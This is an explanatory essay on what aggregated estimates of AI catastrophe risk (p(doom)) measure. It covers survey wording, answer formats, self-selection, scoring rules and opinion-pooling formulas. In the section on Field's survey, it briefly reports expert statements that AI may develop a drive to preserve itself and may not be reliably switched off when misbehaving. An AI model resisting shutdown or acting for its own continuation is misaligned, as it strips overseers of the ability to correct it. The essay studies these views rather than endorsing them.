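# What Aggregated Figures on AI Catastrophe Risk Measure

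## Which figures on AI catastrophe are quoted, and what would make one a probability?

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill much of humanity, drive it to extinction or permanently take control away from it come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, prediction markets and public remarks by well-known people. Insiders call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term has no settled meaning. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say it typically means human extinction within the twenty-first century, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that some people also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Published estimates range from below 1% to 99.99%.

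It helps to distinguish three outcomes. A catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Extinction is the end or near-end of the human species. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Under these definitions, an AI system that permanently took over the world but left everyone alive would cause an existential catastrophe without causing a catastrophe.

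### The figures in circulation

One often-quoted figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023, 1,321 of them answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method still lists the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) was still using the 2023 answers as its human baseline.

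The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more recent figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and collected separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress.

A survey of people who work on the problem produced higher figures than either of these. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The organisers warned that such a group probably leans towards people who had already decided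 that the risk was worth devoting their careers to.

Metaculus is a website where users post forecasts and earn scores for accuracy. Its question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) covers near-extinction through AI. Manifold, where people trade on outcomes with play money, has a market on whether AI will "wipe out humanity" before 2100. The listing site Accrue showed that market's price in June 2026.

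Some of the quoted figures come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed, and both Axios articles collect other people's figures.

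| Source and date | Who | Event | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, autumn 2023 (historical) | 1,321 AI authors | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
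| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Metaculus, jzima, as of November 2025 | About 1,700 forecasters | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | Combined forecast 1% |
| Metaculus, lbiii, as of October 2025 | 76 forecasters | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | Combined forecast 2% |
| Manifold, via Accrue, June 2026 | 814 traders | AI "wipes out humanity" | 2100 | Market price 14% |
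| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | One person | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, via Axios, September 2026 | One person | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, via Axios, September 2026 | One person | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Elon Musk, via Axios, September 2026 | One person | "Doom" | None given | About 20% |
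| Roman Yampolskiy, via Axios, September 2026 | One person | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |

### Different events, different deadlines

Hardly any two rows concern the same thing. The Summit question does not mention AI, although people repeat its 25% as a figure for AI risk. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The respondents also disagreed about what they were forecasting. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Some of the spread between 5% and 95% therefore comes from people interpreting the words differently.

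The figures depend heavily on how bad the event has to be. The median LEAP expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The same panel's median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Metaculus shows a similar drop. It gives 35% to world population falling by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and 27% to AI being the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. If both questions refer to the same kind of disaster, the product is about 9%, compared with the 2% for AI bringing humanity below 5,000 people.

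A study that made headlines in the summer of 2026 shows how easily readers can miss the threshold behind a figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The median LEAP expert put a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even under rapid progress, but the two groups were rating different outcomes. The 272 experts' definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. LEAP's threshold, 10% of the world's population, is over 800 million people.

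The time horizon matters as much. Someone who faces a 1% chance of a house fire each year faces a 26% chance over thirty years. If the yearly risk from AI were constant, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would come to about 54% by 2100, and the Summit's 25% by 2100 would come to a little under 4% per decade. Hubinger's estimate would then be the higher of the two, even though it covers a narrower event. But few people who worry about AI think the risk is constant. They expect most of it to fall around the arrival of systems far more capable than humans, and somebody with that view could say 10% for the next decade and 12% for the century. Nobody can convert an estimate to another horizon without knowing how the person spreads the risk over time, and estimates with no horizon (ESPAI's main question, Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Yampolskiy) are even harder to compare.

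People also quote figures without their conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two more personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50%, with no time horizon in the cited interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he expects either regulation or a slowdown.

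People quickly lose these details when they repeat a figure. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

A consistent person cannot rate extinction through AI as more likely than extinction from any cause, or extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100. No such rule applies to catastrophe and existential catastrophe, since either can happen without the other. Estimates from different groups of people can break these rules. Metaculus gives 2% to near-extinction through AI and 1% to extinction from any cause. These figures are not strictly contradictory, since near-extinction could leave a few thousand survivors, but the more likely explanation is that 76 people answered one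 question and about 1,700 answered the other.

### Asking, scoring and trading

Suppose now that everyone did agree on the event and the date. The numbers would still come about in three quite different ways.

The simplest way to get a figure is to ask people for one. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. For example, someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of three red and seven white balls has a 30% credence in rain. Elicitation is the procedure for getting that number from a person, including its wording, answer format and incentives. An aggregate is a single number computed from many people's credences.

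If five people put the chance of some AI disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by five, is 12.2%. The same answers therefore give two headline figures that differ twelvefold, because the one person at 50% supplies most of the mean. Similarly, ESPAI's mean is three times its median because a minority gave high answers.

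Odds make the differences at the low end of that row easier to see. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 50% is 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, 0.1% is 1 to 999 and 0.01% is 1 to 9,999. The two lowest credences, 0.01% and 0.1%, look almost identical on a percentage scale because they are less than a tenth of a point apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about ten, as do the odds for 0.1% and 1%.

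Forecasting sites also score their users' predictions. On Metaculus, users state a probability, and once the outcome is known, those who gave a higher probability to what happened score better. Over many questions, this makes it possible to check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which they announced a 30% chance. Metaculus has scheduled its extinction question to resolve on 2 January 2100, so for now calibration can only be checked using the same users' forecasts on other questions.

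Markets pay forecasters instead of scoring them. They mainly trade event contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on rain this Saturday costs 30 cents, someone whose credence is 40% expects to gain ten cents by buying it, and someone at 20% expects to gain ten cents by selling. Trading moves the price until buyers and sellers balance. That price can differ from the crowd's credence because it also depends on how traders feel about risk. A homeowner will pay $1,200 a year to insure against a fire whose expected cost is $1,000, because losing the house would hurt far more than paying the premium. This is risk aversion, valuing a gamble below its expected payoff, and it means that two people with the same credence can want to pay different prices. A contract on human extinction has the additional problem that buyers cannot collect if they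 are right, which is why the LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck says that Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls".

Asking people is the only one of the three methods that directly records anyone's credence. A median or a price may not match anyone's belief. No one in the row of five thinks the chance is 12.2%.

### Four things a figure might be

Whether a number deserves the name "probability" depends on what the person quoting it wants it for.

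A figure may simply be a summary of opinion, a true report of what certain people said. The survey figures meet that standard as long as they are quoted with the population surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a near-copy of the ESPAI question to the audience of an AI risk event at Harvard. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The paper suggests that self-selection probably explains much of the gap, along with changes in wording and format and two years of AI progress. Both medians can be accurate because they summarize the opinions of different groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and a reader can accept its 10% as a fact about the models' output without knowing whether to believe it as an estimate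 of the risk. Summaries of opinion are still useful. AI Impacts argues that its survey of AI researchers disproves the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and it can do that even if every individual guess is poor.

More often a reader wants to know what to believe. Gowers (2026), a mathematician who joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute while unsure how worried to be, tries to work this out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Gowers treated intelligent people's high estimates as a reason to study the arguments rather than adopting their numbers. That seems right, since adopting someone else's credence requires grounds for thinking that they know something relevant. The sources are not encouraging on this point. Hinton, whose 10–20% is among the most repeated figures, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making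 a wild guess".

Shendruk makes a different complaint, that p(doom) is a "statistic" without data behind it. This is correct if the figure is treated as a calibrated frequency, like an insurer's rate for house fires, because there is no record of comparable planets on which to count extinctions. But it does not show that a credence is meaningless, since people hold reasonable credences about many one-off events, such as elections. One response is to forecast smaller harms that do leave a record. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds lost. They put the chance of the largest, the death of about a billion people, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5%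 by 2050. Forecasts of the small disasters can be checked within a few years, though success there might not carry over to the large ones.

Finally, a figure may be used to make a decision, in which case its exact size sometimes matters little. Gowers points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 2% to 1.9% or from 40% to 39.9%. The calculation requires an estimate of how much some action would change the risk, and no row of the table contains one. Growiec and Prettner likewise find in their economic model that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction.

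Other decisions do depend on how high the figure is. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require countermeasures. With such a cut-off, it matters a great deal whether the 10% refers to $100 billion in losses or to 800 million deaths, and whether the person who gave the figure meant one in ten. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it the way it would hear Boeing's head of safety give a 10% chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

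## What does a survey answer record?

ESPAI's organisers have published enough detail to trace the process from inviting participants to newspapers reporting the results. The wording of the question, the format of the answer and the choice of who takes part can all change the reported figure.

### From invitation to headline

In October 2023, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It found email addresses for about 20,000 people, 92% of its list. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for a survey that would take about 15 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with a working address.

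To keep the survey short, the organisers showed each person only some of the questions. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

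| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second event should be less likely than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet its median is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and the gap between their means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5% and 10% for these two wordings. The likely cause is the conjunction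 fallacy, in which people judge an outcome with a specific cause to be more probable than the same outcome from any cause.

The fourth row shows an effect in the other direction. The mean was 9%, although one would expect higher answers because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very capable machines would arrive. Dividing 100 points among five outcomes probably held down the highest answers, which contribute most to the mean. The median stayed at 5%.

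According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported in various wordings that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This leaves out disempowerment, which the result also covered. AI Impacts concedes that it does not know how much of the 5% respondents assigned to literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in written comments. The headlines also make 5% sound like a shared opinion, but between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave 10% or more.

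### Who takes part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the published median is too high.

AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the extinction question. It also points out that only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought, including those who could not remember ever thinking about it, compared with 9% among people who had thought about it a lot.

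The last reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the 5% arose because worried researchers flocked to the survey, but it does not cover Dietterich, who stayed away because of his firm views. Other figures from AI Impacts allow a rough estimate of how much such refusals could matter. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or about 8.5% of everyone contacted, stayed out for reasons connected with their opinions. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the remaining non-respondents resemble the people who took part, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which AI Impacts reports is still 5%. A boycott would have to be considerably larger to change the median.

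Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because Mitchell does not usually answer strangers who email asking for more work. Mitchell suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less email. Grace and colleagues' comparison of samples of respondents and non-respondents partly supports this. People with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in industry were 61% as likely. This probably matters little for the median, which was 5% in both industry and academia. Mitchell also objected that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Studying non-respondents cannot correct for that, since the organisers never invited the researchers from those conferences.

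Critics also suspected the organisers of steering the answers, because some of their money came from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that such funding is easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Dietterich objects that some questions require respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes does require that assumption, but the three extinction wordings do not. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without giving a mechanism. The second extinction wording partly specifies one, and it produced the highest figures.

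The audience at Harvard in March 2026 was strongly self-selected, since they had come to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is also a co-author of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Their median is hard to compare with ESPAI's because they were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

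A better comparison comes from three groups that rated an identically worded statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Self-selection is again the obvious explanation for most of the gap. Prior knowledge does not seem to have set the audience apart, since newcomers to the subject gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who knew it well.

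An hour later the median had risen from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers' first answers evidently did not record settled beliefs, although some people may also have felt that a higher number was the polite response to the talk.

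The audience chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", and the organisers replaced each range with its midpoint for the calculations. In the row of five credences, the lowest three (0.01%, 0.1% and 1%) would all be recorded as 2.5%. Even though nobody's credence had changed, the median would rise from 1% to 2.5% and the mean from 12.2% to 14%.

### A percentage or "1 in X"

The answer format had a much larger effect in a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

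The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whom they first asked for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction through AI.

In a follow-up with the same sample, the organisers made two changes. They first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. The median for extinction through AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

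Asking for percentages may inflate small credences. People asked for a percentage think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and someone who means only "very unlikely" may write 5 without considering whether they mean one in twenty or one in a million. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals, and that frequencies can work better there. If so, many of the credences behind ESPAI's 5% may be far smaller.

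The second procedure may also have pushed the answers down. A list that runs to one in ten million suggests that the organisers expect numbers with many zeros. In the "1 in X" format, a bigger X means a smaller risk, but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers sometimes take it the other way round. A respondent who wanted to express alarm could therefore have written a large number by mistake.

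I would not take 1 in 15 million literally in any case.

Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the survey's median comes to about one chance in 1.2 billion per year. A species facing that risk could expect to last over a billion years, but mammal species typically last around one million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a more general reason to distrust very low estimates, which hold only if the arguments behind them are sound. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of their reasons for dismissing extinction, and would put the risk at 1% if those reasons were wrong. The chance of being wrong then contributes 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000, which alone is 150 times the survey's median.

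The two readings could both be true, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributes because it changed the format and the examples together. Separating them would take two more groups, one that sees the examples and answers in percentages and one that answers "1 in X" without examples.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines ESPAI. If respondents whose real guess was 0.0001% felt obliged to enter a whole number, they would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant tiny probabilities. People who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. If reflection made people realise how small a probability they really believed in, one would expect their numbers to be lower.

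The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, since the college graduates answered 5% when asked one way and 1 in 15 million when asked the other. Most of them probably had no particular number in mind and made one up to suit the question. The high answers are better evidence that at least some AI researchers differ from the graduates, because those researchers do seem to regard the risk as substantial. The argument from reflection is hard to assess because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people who are already worried tend to think about the subject more. They also accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though quantitative training might reduce it.

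Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until somebody asks about them, and then to overestimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed to investigate further by asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning, and by testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities. Two years later, AI Impacts still knew of only one observation of the 1-in-X effect. It is not yet known whether AI researchers would respond to it as the graduates did. The next ESPAI could easily test this by giving the second procedure to a random tenth of its respondents.

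### What the respondents have read

If a respondent has no settled number, their answer may mostly express a general outlook on AI. Field (2025) looked for such outlooks in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with various technical terms.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. These clusters don't divide people who worry from people who don't, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic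 risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many respondents had read little of the literature on AI safety, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

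The data support that only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would be expected to know the terms and take the risks seriously. People may well also become worried first and read the literature afterwards. In a small test of whether reading changes minds, Field gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but people with an established view of AI seem to keep it, which fits the XPT results better than those from the newcomers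 at Harvard.

A survey result can also change when someone summarises it. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

### Forecasting the panel instead of the future

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more serious mistake of this kind in November 2025, when it published the first results from LEAP. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of panelists as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030.

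A forecast of what other respondents will say is called a metaprediction. The organisers sensibly asked for one because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. However, the share of the panel that votes for a scenario is not the probability of that scenario.

Election forecasts show the difference between a predicted vote share and a probability of winning. *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) gives an example in which a candidate is expected to get 52% of the two-party vote, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The candidate's chance of winning the popular vote is then about 84%, because the 50% needed to win is one standard error below the forecast, and 84% of a normal distribution lies above that point. If the standard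 error were only half a point, the same 52% would make victory almost certain. Barnfield et al. note that turning a vote share into a probability requires knowing the variance of the estimate, and LEAP did not ask for a variance in its question.

Two experts can expect the same vote share while assigning different probabilities to rapid progress, if they also disagree about how reliable the panel is. One hypothetical expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 16% to choose it if it does not. The expected vote share is 0.10 × 86% + 0.90 × 16% = 23%. Another gives rapid progress a 25% chance but considers the panel more reliable, expecting 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and only 4% if it does not. The expected vote share is again 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%.

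By early December 2025, after critics pointed this out, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but some respondents may have answered a different one. At least one later admitted giving a probability instead of a vote share, and others probably did the same, since the description of the scenarios ran to several pages. The 23% may well be an average of answers to two different questions. Asking for both numbers separately would have avoided this and also shown how much the experts trusted the panel.

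### What happens when accuracy pays

Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to read the question carefully and think about the answer. The payment is usually set by a scoring rule, a formula based on the forecast and the outcome. Under such a rule, reporting their true beliefs is the best strategy only for people who are indifferent to risk.

Take a quadratic scoring rule with a top prize of $100. A forecaster who reports a probability r receives $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the event happens and $100 × (1 − r²) if it does not. If their credence is p, their expected payment works out at

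$100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

Only the last term depends on the report, and it reduces the expected payment least when r equals p. Someone who cares only about the expected payment should therefore report exactly what they believe.

Now suppose the forecaster's credence is 1%. An honest report pays $99.99 if the event does not happen and $1.99 if it does. Reporting 3.6% instead would pay $99.87 or $7.07. The forecaster gives up 12 cents in the likely case to gain about $5 in the unlikely one, and loses about 7 cents on average. A risk-averse person may accept that average loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

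To find out how much insurance they want, suppose that the value they place on a payment is its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Maximising the expected value of that square root gives the condition

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × √[(1 − r²) / (1 − (1 − r)²)].

The left side is the odds the forecaster reports, and p/(1 − p) is the odds they believe. For any report below 50%, the forecaster earns more if the event does not happen, so the square root is greater than 1 and the reported odds are too high. Above 50%, the reported odds are too low. Risk aversion thus pulls every report towards 50%, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% reports about 3.6%.

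The table applies the same calculation to the row of five, next to the effect of the answer ranges at Harvard.

| Credence | Midpoint of the Harvard range | Report of a risk-averse forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.79% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Median: 1%** | **2.5%** | **3.6%** |
| **Mean: 12.2%** | **14%** | **14.2%** |

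The distortion is proportionally largest for the smallest credences. The report for 0.01% is too high by a factor of 17, while the one for 10% is too high by a factor of less than two. These numbers assume that the forecaster considers the prize separately from their other money. If the same person also considered $10,000 of savings, a credence of 1% would lead to a report of 1.005%, and the distortion would hardly matter. It becomes serious when the prize is large compared with what people own, or when they treat it as separate from the rest of their money.

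None of this can explain ESPAI's 5%. Its respondents received the same $50 whatever they answered, so they had no financial risk to insure against and no financial reason to work out whether they meant 5% or 0.5%. They also lost no money by picking a high number to express concern or a low one to express irritation with the question. A scoring rule that pays for accuracy could discourage this for events that people will live to see, but if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to make or receive the payment.

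## What do a median and a mean say when people differ a thousandfold?

Suppose the question was clear, the answer format didn't distort the answers and the payment worked, so that the five answers (0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%) are what five people really believe. The highest is 5,000 times the lowest. Anyone who wants a single number still has to choose a formula, and four common formulas give results from about 0.001% to 12.2%.

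### Four formulas

The median of the row is 1%. The linear pool is the mean, in which some people may count for more than others:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Here p₁ to pₙ are the credences, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, 12.2%.

The log pool uses the geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, one multiplies the odds o₁ to oₙ together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

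O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O/(1 + O).

The odds in the row of five range from 1:9,999 to 1:1. Their product is 1:8.9 billion, and the fifth root of that is 1:97.7, or a probability of 1.01%.

Extremizing pushes an aggregate away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) illustrates one such rule with a power of 2.5. Applying that power to the log pool's odds of 1 to 97.7 gives odds of 1 to 94,000, or about 0.001%, which is about a ninth of the lowest of the five beliefs.

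The table shows what happens to each aggregate when one person changes their mind.

| Change | Median | Linear pool | Log pool | Log pool, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 50% rises to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 1% rises to 5% | 5% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.01% falls to 0.000001% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.16% | 0.00001% |

The linear pool depends almost entirely on the people at 50% and 10%. If the other three switched to zero, the mean would still be 12.0%. The log pool depends on ratios, so it falls sixfold if the most sceptical person divides their estimate by ten thousand, even though that lowers the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The median changes only if the middle person changes their answer or somebody else crosses to the other side of it. The median nearly equals the log pool in the first row because the five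 odds happen to be spaced about tenfold apart.

An answer of exactly zero makes the log pool zero, whatever the other answers are. Analysts therefore replace zeros with some small number, and with only five people the choice of number can change the result a lot. If the most sceptical person said zero, replacing it with one in a trillion instead of one in a million would lower the log pool about sixteenfold.

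### Merging outcomes and learning from evidence

Suppose two people both put existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. One divides this into 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% to each outcome, which preserves the 10% total. The log pool takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each outcome (3%, 3%, and 90% for no catastrophe) and scales the results up until they total 100%. Extinction and disempowerment then get 3.125% each, so the pooled chance of an existential catastrophe is 6.25%, although both people said 10%.

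If the organisers had asked only about existential catastrophe as a whole, the log pool would have been 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, show the same effect with forecasts of heavy and light rain. The linear pool avoids this effect because its probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, count this as a protection against manipulation, since nobody can change the result by adding or removing outcomes.

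The log pool handles new evidence better than the mean does. Suppose all five people learn of an alarming incident and agree that it was ten times as likely to happen if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, then multiplies everyone's odds by ten. The new credences are 0.1%, 1%, 9.2%, 52.6% and 90.9%, and their mean is 30.8%. But averaging the old credences first gives 12.2%, and updating that figure on the same evidence gives 58.2%. The log pool gives 9.3% in either order, because multiplying everyone's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten.

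No rule combines all these advantages. Elkin and Pettigrew state the result in terms of four requirements:

- If everyone holds the same opinions, the group holds them too.
- The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- No single member always determines the result.
- Pooling first and then learning from shared evidence gives the same result as learning first and then pooling.

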